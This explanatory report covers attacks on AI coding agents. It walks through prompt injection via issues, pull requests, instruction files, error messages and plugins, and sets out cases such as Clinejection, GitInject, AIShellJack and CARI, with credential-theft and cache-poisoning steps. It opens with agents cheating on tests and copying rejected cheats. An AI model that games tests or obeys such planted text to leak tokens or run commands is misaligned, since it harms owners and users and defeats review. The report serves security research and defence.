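In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer replaced the automatic check. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, a miss rate of 0.6%. Given the sample size, the true rate on these tasks is probably below about 3%. However, these cheats were fairly easy to spot because the code often named the exact test inputs. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often a reviewer would miss a subtle security hole.

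The reviewer was GPT-5.6 Luna, the same model as the agents that cheated. It could evidently recognise a cheat in another agent's code, so a separate review is useful even when both agents use the same model. A review is less likely to help when the agent that wrote the code has misunderstood the task, since a reviewer with the same training may misunderstand it in the same way.

Rejecting the cheats did not stop them from spreading. After the review, 172 other agents saw a cheat in the shared file, nearly always with the label "rejected", and 59 of them cheated anyway. One likely reason is that the rejected code still showed them how to pass the faulty test. On a public project, rejected pull requests usually remain readable, so a coding agent that searches old discussions for ideas may find similar examples. Vaid suggests studying whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help,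 but did not test this.

A mistaken approval is worse, because later agents may treat the cheat as permitted. Reversing the approval helped only partly. When the file included a note that an audit had overturned it, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents cheated if the system had not yet labelled the code, but 82% did if the system had already accepted the code. Vaid therefore recommends checking all work before the system accepts it, using tests the author can't see.

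A reviewing agent that relies on the coding agent's summary can miss obstacles the summary leaves out, even when there are hidden tests. The reviewer needs the test runner's own output, which shows which tests ran, which failed and which never started.

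## How an outsider's text takes over an agent in a build pipeline

On a public project, anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue or a pull request, and many projects automatically start an agent when someone does. The agent reads the stranger's text on a build machine that often holds a token, and the agent may also have a shell. If the text contains instructions and the model follows them, the stranger can run commands on that machine without permission to change the project's code.

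### From an opened issue to a running agent

GitHub Actions, GitHub's build pipeline, runs jobs defined by workflow files in the repository. These files list the events that start a job and the steps it runs. Microsoft (2026) describes how a workflow that includes an agent turns a stranger's text into an action. When someone opens an issue, GitHub starts the job on a fresh runner, and the workflow copies the issue's title and body into a prompt alongside the owner's instructions. Any tools the model then calls, such as a file reader, a shell or a connector that posts comments, run with the job's credentials.

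This setup often meets all three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta. The runner holds secrets, the prompt contains a stranger's text, and the agent can publish what it finds by posting a comment, editing the issue or writing to the job's log, which anyone can read on a public project. The attacker can also learn how the agent works from the workflow file, which is public and lists the agent's triggers and often its tools.

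Daelman reported in *PromptPwnd* in December 2025 that, by default, the standard workflow components for Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run only when the person who triggers them can already write to the repository. Owners can switch off this check so that the agent also serves outsiders. In tests by Daelman's employer, Aikido Security, an attacker who could trigger Claude with the check off could almost always obtain a privileged token.

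GitHub also withholds a project's secrets from pull requests that come from a fork, an outsider's own copy of the repository. A workflow can get around this by using the `pull_request_target` trigger, which runs with the project's own permissions. Projects that want an agent to review every outside contribution have a reason to loosen both settings.

Removing the agent's shell access doesn't always help, because some workflows paste the model's answer into a shell command. An attacker then only has to make the model answer with text that the shell will execute. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) reports that a scanner found 519 injection flaws in workflows. Of these, 93 came from an old version of GitHub's official starter template, which asked a model to summarise each new issue and put the summary into a command. GitHub has corrected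 the template, but projects that copied the old version still have the flaw.

An agent can also do harm without shell access. Microsoft found an attacker experimenting on a copy of a large documentation project, where the triage agent could only search and read files and open pull requests. In an issue, the attacker asked for "diagnostic telemetry" and listed the steps. The agent opened a pull request containing hidden code that would have stolen site visitors' session tokens if a maintainer had merged it.

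### Titles and comments, or an instruction file

An outsider's text can reach the model by two routes. The first is a title, description or comment, which arrives as user content, part of the material the agent has to work on. Developers train models to distrust instructions found there, and strong models increasingly refuse to follow them.

The other route uses an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, which a coding agent loads as guidance from the project's owner. These files normally describe how to build the project or which conventions to follow, but an outsider can add or change one in a pull request. When the job starts, it copies the proposed version of the project, including the outsider's file, onto the runner. The agent's harness finds and loads the file before the review begins. Anthropic's component also includes an instruction for Claude to "always read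 and follow" CLAUDE.md.

The agent takes its guidance from the same unmerged contribution it is supposed to check. A model that has learned to refuse instructions in a pull request description may still follow them in a file the outsider contributed, because it cannot reliably tell that file from one the owner wrote.

The usual advice for pipeline owners is never to run a stranger's code with the project's privileges, and so to avoid `pull_request_target`. This advice doesn't cover instruction files, because they contain ordinary sentences rather than code, and the owner's own agent acts on them.

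### GitInject's live tests

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes on real pipelines. For each run, its software creates a temporary public repository, installs a workflow, opens a malicious issue or pull request and lets GitHub's own runner execute the workflow. It then checks the repository for signs that the attack succeeded, such as a token in a public comment, and deletes the repository. Simulated tests miss many of these attacks because they leave out the files and credentials on a real runner.

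The study covers eleven attack scenarios and five workflows from four providers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, the maker of an open-source coding agent. Isbarov and colleagues ran each scenario five times with each model they tested it on, and all five runs always agreed. They counted a scenario as successful against a workflow if at least one model fell for it:

| Attack class | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Cline | Total |
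|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing credentials | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 5 of 10 |
| Corrupting a review | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | n/a | 5 of 6 |
| Listing private repositories | 0 of 1 | n/a | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Running up the owner's bill | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 4 |

Every provider was vulnerable to at least one attack that the study rates as high severity. This finding is weakest for Cline, because its agent was using the small model gpt-4o-mini when it listed the owner's private repositories in a public reply. The only other attack that worked on Cline increased the bill.

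In one attack on a code review by Claude, the pull request added code to protect web forms against forged requests. The time this code took to compare secret tokens revealed how much of a guess was correct, so an attacker could work out a token by measuring response times. The pull request also added a CLAUDE.md file, which said that a separate security team reviewed such comparisons and that the reviewer shouldn't flag them. Claude flagged the flaw when the file was absent, but with the file present it called the comparison appropriate and raised only unrelated points.

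This attack is the pipeline equivalent of making a SOC agent dismiss a true alert. It steals nothing and needs no shell access, and the maintainer sees an ordinary review with sensible comments on other matters.

The attack that runs up the owner's bill worked everywhere but does the least damage. A pull request description that filled the 65,536-character limit and asked for a very long answer cost the owner $1.11 at Claude Opus 4.7 prices, or $0.32 if the model refused. A hundred of these would cost at most $111, which would be a nuisance to most companies but might matter to a volunteer project.

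### How the routes compare across models

The difference between the routes is clearest in the results for individual models, which leave out the billing attack and the Cline workflow:

| Model | Attacks through titles, descriptions and issues | Attacks through instruction files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
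| gpt-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Attacks through titles, descriptions and issues succeeded in 4 of 30 cases, compared with 14 of 18 through instruction files. The two sets of attacks were partly different, so Isbarov and colleagues also tested identical instructions in an instruction file and in a pull request description, using the seven models that had followed an instruction file. Only the instruction file worked in 10 of the 14 comparisons, and both routes worked in the other four.

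The attacks' exact wording made little difference. Isbarov and colleagues had another model rewrite two of the attacks ten times for each route, and tried every version once on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 versions placed in an instruction file succeeded, and all 20 placed in a pull request description failed.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest models tested from their companies, resisted both instruction-file attacks, which suggests that training can help. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the study, followed both. Two attacks per model are too few to show a trend, and all three companies have released newer models since. With only five runs, even an attack that failed every time could have a true success rate as high as 43%.

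The instruction-file attack also works outside GitHub. Isbarov and colleagues wrote similar workflows for GitLab, a rival code-hosting service, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, using Claude Code as the agent. Two attacks through CLAUDE.md succeeded in all five runs on each platform. The same attacks through a pull request description always failed on GitHub and GitLab, but on Hugging Face they stole a token in all five runs and corrupted a review in one of five. The Hugging Face attacks probably succeeded because the agent there doesn't separate user content from the owner's guidance, though Isbarov and colleagues did not confirm this.

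They also searched GitHub in September 2026 and found about 30,300 public workflow files that call Claude's component, 2,200 that call Codex's and 1,600 that call Gemini's. Most of these may be safe from strangers, since Claude's and Codex's components ignore people without write access by default, but the search did not check the files' settings.

### A poisoned CLAUDE.md in a real project

An attacker has already tried to control an agent by changing the instruction file of a working project. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes an account that called itself an autonomous security research agent and attacked several repositories in early 2026. On 28 February, the account opened a pull request to ambient-code/platform that replaced the project's CLAUDE.md with instructions for the reviewing agent to add a message to the project's front page, commit the change and post a false approval.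 In a second pull request, the account disguised similar instructions as review guidelines.

The workflow was risky because it used `pull_request_target`, let any GitHub user trigger the agent and loaded the attacker's file as the project's own guidance. But the agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised both attempts, refused and warned the maintainers not to merge. The workflow also limited the agent to a few commands for reading and commenting on pull requests, so it couldn't have committed the change even if it had complied.

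Sonnet 4.6 may resist such files better than Sonnet 4.5, which followed every one in GitInject. But the attacks were also very different. It would be odd for a project's owner to ask an agent to vandalise a front page or fake an approval, whereas many owners might say that another team handles a certain kind of check. Sonnet 4.6's refusals are therefore weak evidence that it would resist a file making that claim.

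### Credentials left on the runner

A hijacked agent can steal only what it can reach, but runners often hold more credentials than the owner realises. Near the start of most jobs, a standard step called checkout copies the repository onto the runner. By default, it also saves the job's token, lightly encoded, in the repository's git configuration file so that later steps can fetch or push code without signing in again.

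Three simpler ways of stealing the token failed in GitInject. The sandbox removed the token from the environment of the agent's shell commands, and network rules blocked connections to outside servers. But a copy remained in the configuration file, and Codex's sandbox lets the agent read files. With gpt-4o-mini, instructions in a pull request description were enough to make Codex post the token in a public comment. GPT-5 refused the instructions in the description but leaked the token when they came in an AGENTS.md file.

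The test counted a success as soon as the token appeared, but a leaked token can do only what its permissions allow. The damage could therefore range from very little to control of the repository.

Google's workflow for Gemini configures checkout not to leave the token behind, but the runner also holds the owner's key to the Gemini service. The agent's software removes that key from the shell commands it starts but keeps a copy in its own memory, where those commands can still find it. Isbarov and colleagues first put a request for the key in a pull request description, and all three Gemini models failed to supply it. The theft worked every time once they put the same request in GEMINI.md. To run this test, they had to switch the workflow to `pull_request_target`, an option that Google documents with a security warning, because GitHub would otherwise have withheld the key.

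Microsoft found a similar gap in Claude Code. Anthropic had isolated the agent's shell commands and stripped credentials from their environment, but the agent's file-reading tool ran inside the main program, so it could open a system file that lists the program's secrets, including the owner's Anthropic key. Claude would probably have refused to print an obvious key, and GitHub hides keys it recognises. Microsoft got past both protections by presenting the request as a compliance review and asking for the key in a slightly altered form. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic blocked access to such files six days later.

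In each of these cases, someone had removed a credential from one place and left it in another. Owners can close some of these gaps easily, in one case by adding a single line to the workflow file.

### Titles and comments that still worked

Several researchers have taken over real products through titles and comments. GitInject's results don't show that such text is nearly harmless when the model is strong, because attackers can choose wordings other than the ones it tested.

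Daelman was the first to disclose the general pattern. The main example was the repository for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, where a Gemini model sorted new issues. Aikido Security copied the workflow to a private test repository and opened an issue that complained about a login button, followed by a block of text labelled as an addition to GEMINI.md, the agent's instruction file. The model treated the block as genuine and wrote the test credentials into the issue. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. Aikido, which sells a scanner for the problem, says the pattern also affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, which it doesn't name.

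In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack called "Comment and Control", which worked on agents from three companies. The name is a pun on "command and control", the servers that intruders use to direct infected machines. Guan needed no such server, because the instructions and the stolen credentials both travelled through GitHub. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a repost of Guan's account, gives the details:

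| Agent | Where the instructions were | Where the credentials appeared | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | A comment presented as a security finding | Rated it critical, blocked one command, paid $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Title and comments of an issue | A public comment | Paid $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden text in an issue | An encoded file in a pull request | Called it a known limitation, paid $500 |

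The attacks on Claude and Gemini started as soon as someone opened a pull request or commented on an issue. For Copilot, a maintainer first had to assign the issue to the agent. The maintainer would see only a harmless request because the attacker's instructions were inside an HTML comment, which the model reads but GitHub doesn't display.

Copilot also had three protections outside the model, and Guan got past all of them. GitHub removed secrets from the agent's shell commands, but other programs on the runner still held them. A scanner checked the agent's changes for tokens but missed those the agent had encoded. A firewall blocked most outside addresses, but it had to allow GitHub, so the agent could commit the stolen data to a pull request.

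SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that all three companies confirmed the findings. Guan told the outlet that Google's fix added warnings to the agent's instructions but left its tools unchanged. Anthropic's fix blocked the one command the attack had used to list secrets. Guan did not try to defeat that fix, but pointed out that other commands can produce the same information. Anthropic said it had not designed the component to withstand prompt injection, so it doesn't claim that running the component on outsiders' pull requests is safe.

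Whether an attack succeeds probably depends as much on the request as on the model. Several of GitInject's failed attacks asked fairly openly for a token, a request that a well-trained model has learned to treat as suspicious. An attacker can instead ask for something developers do every day, such as installing a package. Such a request exposed the release credentials of Cline's coding agent.

### The Cline case, link by link

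On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that started Claude Opus 4.5 whenever someone opened an issue. The agent was supposed to give each issue a first response. Any GitHub user could trigger the agent, which could run shell commands and write files.

Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, explains how an outsider could get from there to Cline's release credentials by opening a single issue:

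1. **The issue title.** The workflow copied the title straight into Claude's prompt. Khan wrote a title that looked like an error message and said Claude had to install a helper tool before continuing.
2. **The triage agent.** The tool's address appeared to belong to Cline's own repository. GitHub lets people reach a change in a fork through the address of the original project, so the package could in fact be the attacker's. Claude had no obvious reason to distrust it.
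3. **The package install.** Packages can carry a script that runs automatically during installation. Claude asked only for the installation and never saw the script, which could run anything the attacker wanted.
4. **The shared build cache.** The triage job could not change Cline's code and had no release credentials. But it shared a cache, a store of previously downloaded packages, with the job that published a new test version every night. The attacker could replace packages in the cache with malicious ones.
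5. **The release credentials.** At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly job would load the malicious packages and run the attacker's code while holding the tokens for publishing Cline.

The cache had some protection, since a job can't overwrite an existing entry. But once the cache exceeds 10 gigabytes, GitHub deletes the least recently used entries. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine packages, then store malicious ones under the same names. Until November 2025, GitHub deleted old entries only once a day. It then began deleting them immediately, which made the attack practical within a single job.

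The tokens for nightly releases could also publish production releases. This is because the two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tie a token to the publisher, and npm, the registry for its command-line tool, ties it to the package. Cline told Khan that it required a maintainer's approval for production releases, but anyone who stole a nightly token could publish one without that approval.

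Khan demonstrated only part of this chain. He tested a copy of the repository with his own Anthropic key, and Claude installed the package in every attempt. He did not attack Cline's own cache or take Cline's tokens, although he had used the cache technique in earlier reports to other projects.

A model that refuses to hand over a token may still install the program that steals it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all four of GitInject's attacks through titles, descriptions and issues, but in this case the later Opus 4.5 followed Khan's title every time.

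### From the report to the unauthorised release

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and got no answer for more than five weeks:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage workflow |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately, then follows up on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens an issue with a malicious title in Cline's repository |
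| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release job fails in ways that suggest someone has tampered with the cache |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings, and Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes and starts replacing its credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan they hold working Cline credentials |
| 11 February | Cline says it has replaced all its publishing credentials |
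| 17 February | Someone publishes an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool |

Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that staff deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. They checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed token.

At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports that the security company StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged it 14 minutes later. Earlier versions had come from Cline's pipeline with a cryptographic record of their origin, but this one came from an ordinary user account and had no such record. Users or automated systems downloaded it roughly 4,000 times in the eight or so hours before Cline withdrew it. The number of people affected is unknown, because one pipeline can download a package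 many times.

The release contained one change, a script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. OSV's security advisory, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the incident as low severity. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install secretly because it has broad access to a machine and can run permanently in the background. But Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs points out that the script did not start the background program (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). The low rating is fair for what the release did, but it is a poor measure of the risk, because the same token could have published a program that stole developers' passwords. The extension for code editors, which had over five million installs, was not affected because Cline had correctly replaced the extension's tokens on 9 February.

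### What is known of the real intruder

The intruder probably learned the method from Khan's tests. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used a public archive of GitHub activity to recover the deleted issue of 28 January. The issue's title closely followed those in Khan's test repository, which had been public since early January. Whoever opened the issue used an account whose name imitated GitHub's own automation, and about five minutes later closed the issue and changed its title to "user error".

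The issue pointed Claude to a package in the account's own fork, whose installation script fetched and ran another program. Three days later, the nightly release job began to fail. Khan recognised the pattern as one left by Cacheract, a tool he had published to demonstrate cache attacks. Bargury attributes the credential theft to this account with high confidence. He thinks its owner was a bug hunter showing that the attack worked, because the release was harmless. The account had also just tried a different attack on a test repository where the software company New Relic invited researchers to look for flaws.

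Other accounts disagree about how much of this has been confirmed. The Hacker News describes Khan's chain and says "this is exactly what happened", but adds that nobody knows who was responsible. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says an unknown actor exploited the same flaw. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026), however, says the exact method of the theft has not been publicly confirmed. Khan calls the triage workflow the most obvious way in and says the intruder was "presumably" someone who exploited the same flaw. Cline explains how the chain could have exposed its tokens and says a third party used one, but does not state outright that the third party obtained it that way.

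SafeDep's wording is the most accurate, although the chain is by far the most likely explanation. The malicious issue, the signs of a poisoned cache and the anonymous message about working credentials are consistent with it and occurred in the right order. But there is no public evidence that the token left Cline's runner, or that the account that opened the issue is connected to the person who published version 2.3.0. Cline told Khan in February that it was still reviewing its past workflow activity, and the logs of the nightly job are the most likely place to find that evidence.

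## Instruction files, plugins and connected tools on developers' machines

Many developers run coding agents on their own computers, in an editor or a terminal. A build pipeline's runner is temporary and usually holds only a few tokens, but a developer's laptop may hold years of files, saved logins and SSH keys to the company's servers. The agent runs with the developer's privileges, so it can often reach all of these. If an attacker makes the agent change the laptop's settings, the change remains after the task ends.

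The main safeguard is that the developer can watch what the agent does. Coding agents normally ask permission before running a command, and some show a warning before working in an unfamiliar folder. But *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can turn on automatic approval to save time. Attackers can also bypass these checks. A malicious configuration file could make Claude Code run code before its warning appeared, and text hidden in source files could make GitHub Copilot turn on automatic approval.

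A developer who does read the prompts may still see no reason to refuse. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) reports on research that traced such installations to agents including Claude and Codex. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, says that agents take vendors' documentation as the truth and that the people supervising them don't question it either.

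### AIShellJack: 314 attacks through rule files

Developers share instruction files much as they share code. One public collection of rules for coding agents has more than 33,000 stars on GitHub. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when such a file is malicious.

The test framework, AIShellJack, paired each of five rule files from that collection with a matching open-source project. It inserted a short paragraph into each file that presented an attack as a compulsory debugging step to complete before any other work. The 314 attacks covered 70 techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods that real intruders use, such as searching for passwords or creating user accounts. The framework then asked the agent to tidy up the project's code and recorded every command the agent ran.

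| Editor | Model | Successful attacks on the TypeScript project |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor 1.2.2 | Auto mode, in which Cursor picks the model | 83.4% |
| Cursor 1.2.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% or 77% (the paper gives both) |
| Cursor 1.2.2 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code 1.102 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code 1.102 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The study's headline attack success rate of 84% is the highest among the five projects in Cursor's Auto mode, and the lowest was 66.9%. An attack counted as successful even if the agent carried out only part of it, but a manual check found that 89.6% of the successes did everything the attacker wanted. Both editors had automatic approval switched on, so the figures show what the agents attempted without human intervention.

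The developer's request had little effect on whether the attacks worked. When the developer asked for a rewrite of the project's README and didn't mention the rules, 18 of 20 attacks still succeeded. The attacker's wording had a much larger effect, and without the heading that called the step mandatory, only 0 or 1 in 20 succeeded.

Blocking the terminal would not have solved the problem. In another test, the planted text told the agent to write the attack into the project's main program and run it. The malicious code ended up in that program in 277 of 314 cases. A developer who later starts the program to test it will run the attack without seeing a command to approve.

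These versions date from mid-2025. Liu and colleagues have not published results for newer ones, and their 2026 article repeats the old figures. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the instruction files in GitInject, so a crude "mandatory first step" instruction would probably fail more often today. The 84% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the risk of using a current agent.

Newer models do follow other planted text, however. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on Claude Code and Codex that worked with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The user only had to ask the agent to assess a third-party library's code. The Hacker News explains an attack of this kind, in which the library's README recommends running a security-checking script before submitting changes. The agent treats the script as part of its task and runs it, which starts the attacker's program.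 Claude Code's folder warning covers certain configuration files, and Anthropic has released three patches against attacks through them, but a README triggers no warning because it is ordinary text.

### An AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes how the company's monitoring software stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing function-color, a known malicious package. Someone had started the agent in the Downloads folder, and it was following an AGENTS.md file there. According to *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026), the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines and, near the end, presented the installation as preparation for the user's task.

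Forever Security showed that a web page can put such a file there, because browsers let a page start a download and choose the file's name. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save the file with only a notification, while Brave asks first. But nobody knows how the file reached this customer, so it may not have come from a web page.

The researchers ran the attacker's file unchanged in an isolated virtual machine. Codex added an entry to its own settings that would start the attacker's command in every later session, in any folder. The attack worked in more than 90% of attempts. Nearly all attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once. Deleting AGENTS.md afterwards would leave the altered settings in place.

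For Claude Code, the attackers wrote their own CLAUDE.md file, in which they described their server as an internal gateway and asked the agent to send its traffic there. The traffic included the user's login token, and the server could send back commands in place of the model's replies. The attack worked about half the time, though published accounts differ on whether this means stealing the token or running commands.

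David also notes that the campaign behind function-color delivers Windows malware, but the planted file used a macOS tool to start the installation. It is therefore unclear how much harm the package would have done on the customer's machine.

Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, says that about half of its customers have run an agent in a Downloads folder. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out that nobody independent has checked the company's figures. KIberblick adds that since September, Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md when a folder contains no CLAUDE.md, so one planted file can now reach both products.

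OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment on the research, but both advise developers to start agents in a project's own folder. Forever Security itself thinks there is nothing to patch, because the agents are meant to follow the instruction file. This view is too lenient on the vendors, who could make agents get the user's confirmation before following a downloaded instruction file, as operating systems already do before running a downloaded program.

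### Plugin4Shell and the unchecked pin

Developers install plugins from a marketplace to give an agent extra tools. The marketplace can pin a plugin to one reviewed version to stop its owner from adding malicious code after the review. It records the version's commit hash, a 40-character fingerprint that git, the standard version-control program, assigns to each saved state of the code. Any later change produces a different hash, so in theory the agent will install only the reviewed code.

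AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* revealed in September 2026 that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all asked git for a plugin's pinned hash but did not check that the code they received matched it. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) explains that whoever controlled the plugin's repository could create a branch (a separate line of development) named after the pinned hash. The agent then fetched the code on that branch, while the pin still appeared to be in force.

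If automatic updates were on, the malicious version could install and run without any action by the user. The attacker still needed control of the plugin's repository, either as its owner or by breaking into the owner's account. The "millions of agents affected" in AIR Security's title are presumably the agents in use, not machines that anyone attacked.

The flaw is in the ordinary software that downloads the plugin, so an attacker doesn't have to deceive the model. Even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have reduced the exposure. Marketplaces couldn't fix the flaw, so developers had to update the agent itself. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) lists Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0 as the first safe versions. As of 21 September, Copilot had no fix, and Gemini CLI would not get one because it had been discontinued.

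### The backdoored Claude Code extension

Updating promptly also carries a risk. On 29 October 2026, a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was available in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) summarises Cursor's notice, which names versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 for Windows and macOS. Only people who installed or updated the extension from there during those hours need to act. A member of Anthropic's technical staff said on X that the versions on the company's official channels were unaffected.

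This was an ordinary supply-chain attack, like the unauthorised release of Cline. The malicious code was in the extension, so the attack did not depend on a model reading or following instructions. It would also have worked with a colour theme for the editor, but posing as a popular coding agent is more attractive to attackers because its users are developers with valuable credentials.

A security team responding to the Cursor incident can search its machines for two version numbers and one date. After a prompt injection, all the installed software may be genuine, so the team has to find out what the agent read and what it then did.

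Some malicious project files work even if no model reads them. Google Cloud describes a task file in a project's Cursor folder that could download and run hidden code when someone opened the project in an editor. Google has linked the file to an attacker it tracks. An agent's resistance to planted instructions doesn't protect against this, because the editor acts on the file directly.

### Text that arrives through connected services

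Agents also take in outside text while they work, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other services. Someone who can write to one of those services can feed text to the agent without changing the developer's files.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) describes such a route through GitHub. In its example, an issue contains a hidden request to list the contents of the folder where developers keep their SSH keys. The agent reads the issue through GitHub's MCP connector and then looks in the folder. The developer isn't asked for approval, because the agent's settings already allow it to read files. In Willison's earlier example the attacker wanted private repositories, but an agent on a laptop can also reach files that were never on GitHub.

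Tenet's attack through Sentry worked in a similar way, with a fake error report instead of the issue. Liu and colleagues describe further cases in Cursor. If a developer asked Cursor's agent to summarise a Slack channel, a single message in the channel with hidden instructions could take over the agent. In Cursor versions before 2.0, hidden text on a web page could make the agent run commands on the developer's machine without approval.

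### CARI: an attack inside the error message

In these cases the attacker plants the text and waits. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), short for cross-boundary adversarial runtime injection, studies an attacker who answers the agent directly.

Fu and colleagues' experiment used a small to-do-list application in which the attacker controls the backend, the part that runs on a server. Another developer's agent has to find out why a test against that backend fails. When the agent runs the test, the backend returns an error message with a plausible cause and a "recovery step", which is the attack. The experiment covered ten attacks on five models in four programming languages, with 15 runs of each combination. The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 runs (94.8%). This average includes some mild actions, such as reporting the machine's network address, which worked every time.

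Another experiment put the same text in three places. The task directed the agent to the text, so the agent always saw it.

| Where the agent met the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A document about debugging | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log related to the failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| The error message returned by its own test | 93.3% | 97.8% |

An agent repairing software has to act on error messages, and this one comes in response to something the agent has just done. It is therefore reasonable for the model to trust the message, even though the person who controls a backend has no right to instruct an agent on someone else's laptop.

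These figures come from a simple research harness. In commercial products the average fell to 61.3% for Codex with GPT-5.4-mini and 58.7% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, but the results varied widely between attacks:

| Attack | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Install a package the attacker chose | 93.3% | 100% |
| Send an SSH key to the attacker's server | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| Send an API key to the attacker's server | 86.7% | 53.3% |
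| Loosen the permissions on a file | 0% (46.7% after rewording) | 0% (40.0%) |
| Let the attacker's SSH key log in | 0% (33.3% after rewording) | 0% (40.0%) |

The rewording replaced explicit commands and file names with vaguer language about diagnosis and repair. The products had therefore been reacting partly to suspicious words rather than to the action itself.

The tests used fake keys, and a local test service stood in for the attacker's server. An agent might be less likely to send a key to an unknown outside address. The attacker also has to control something the victim's agent needs to test, which limits the attack to colleagues, suppliers and anyone who has broken into their systems. Fu and colleagues don't claim that the same rates would hold in real projects.

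An attacker who stays in the conversation can also waste a company's money. One version of the error message contained a claim that the first 99 failures were normal and an instruction to keep retrying. A task that normally used fewer than 10,000 tokens (words or word fragments) then used between 2.7 million and 45 million, depending on the model. In another test, the hijacked agent copied the instruction into a new test file. A fresh agent that ran the file did the same, and the instruction spread through all five agents in the experiment.

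A general warning that error messages may contain unsafe instructions helped very little. The attacks still succeeded in 94.7% of runs with Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% with GPT-5.4-mini. A strict list of forbidden operations cut these rates to 6.0% and 11.3%. But when Fu and colleagues then made similar but legitimate requests, Sonnet 4.5 completed only 60.7% of them and GPT-5.4-mini 20.7%.

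## How often these attacks happen outside the laboratory

Most of the success rates in the previous sections come from researchers attacking systems they set up themselves. These tests show what can happen, but a company deciding how much to spend on defence also needs to know how often anyone attempts these attacks. Attempts are easiest to find in public GitHub projects, because an attacker who wants to reach a project's agent usually has to leave text where anyone can inspect it.

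### Searching GitHub for text that only agents see

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for instructions to AI agents. These included every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95 million in total. The rest came from GH Archive, a partial record of GitHub activity, and went back to August 2025.

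Keyword searching failed. Nakibly and Babo searched one month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection, and initial filtering left 123 candidates. Of these, 116 were false alarms. Some contained an ordinary phrase such as "new instructions", and others were vulnerability reports that quoted an attack. Keyword searches also miss attacks that use different wording or another language.

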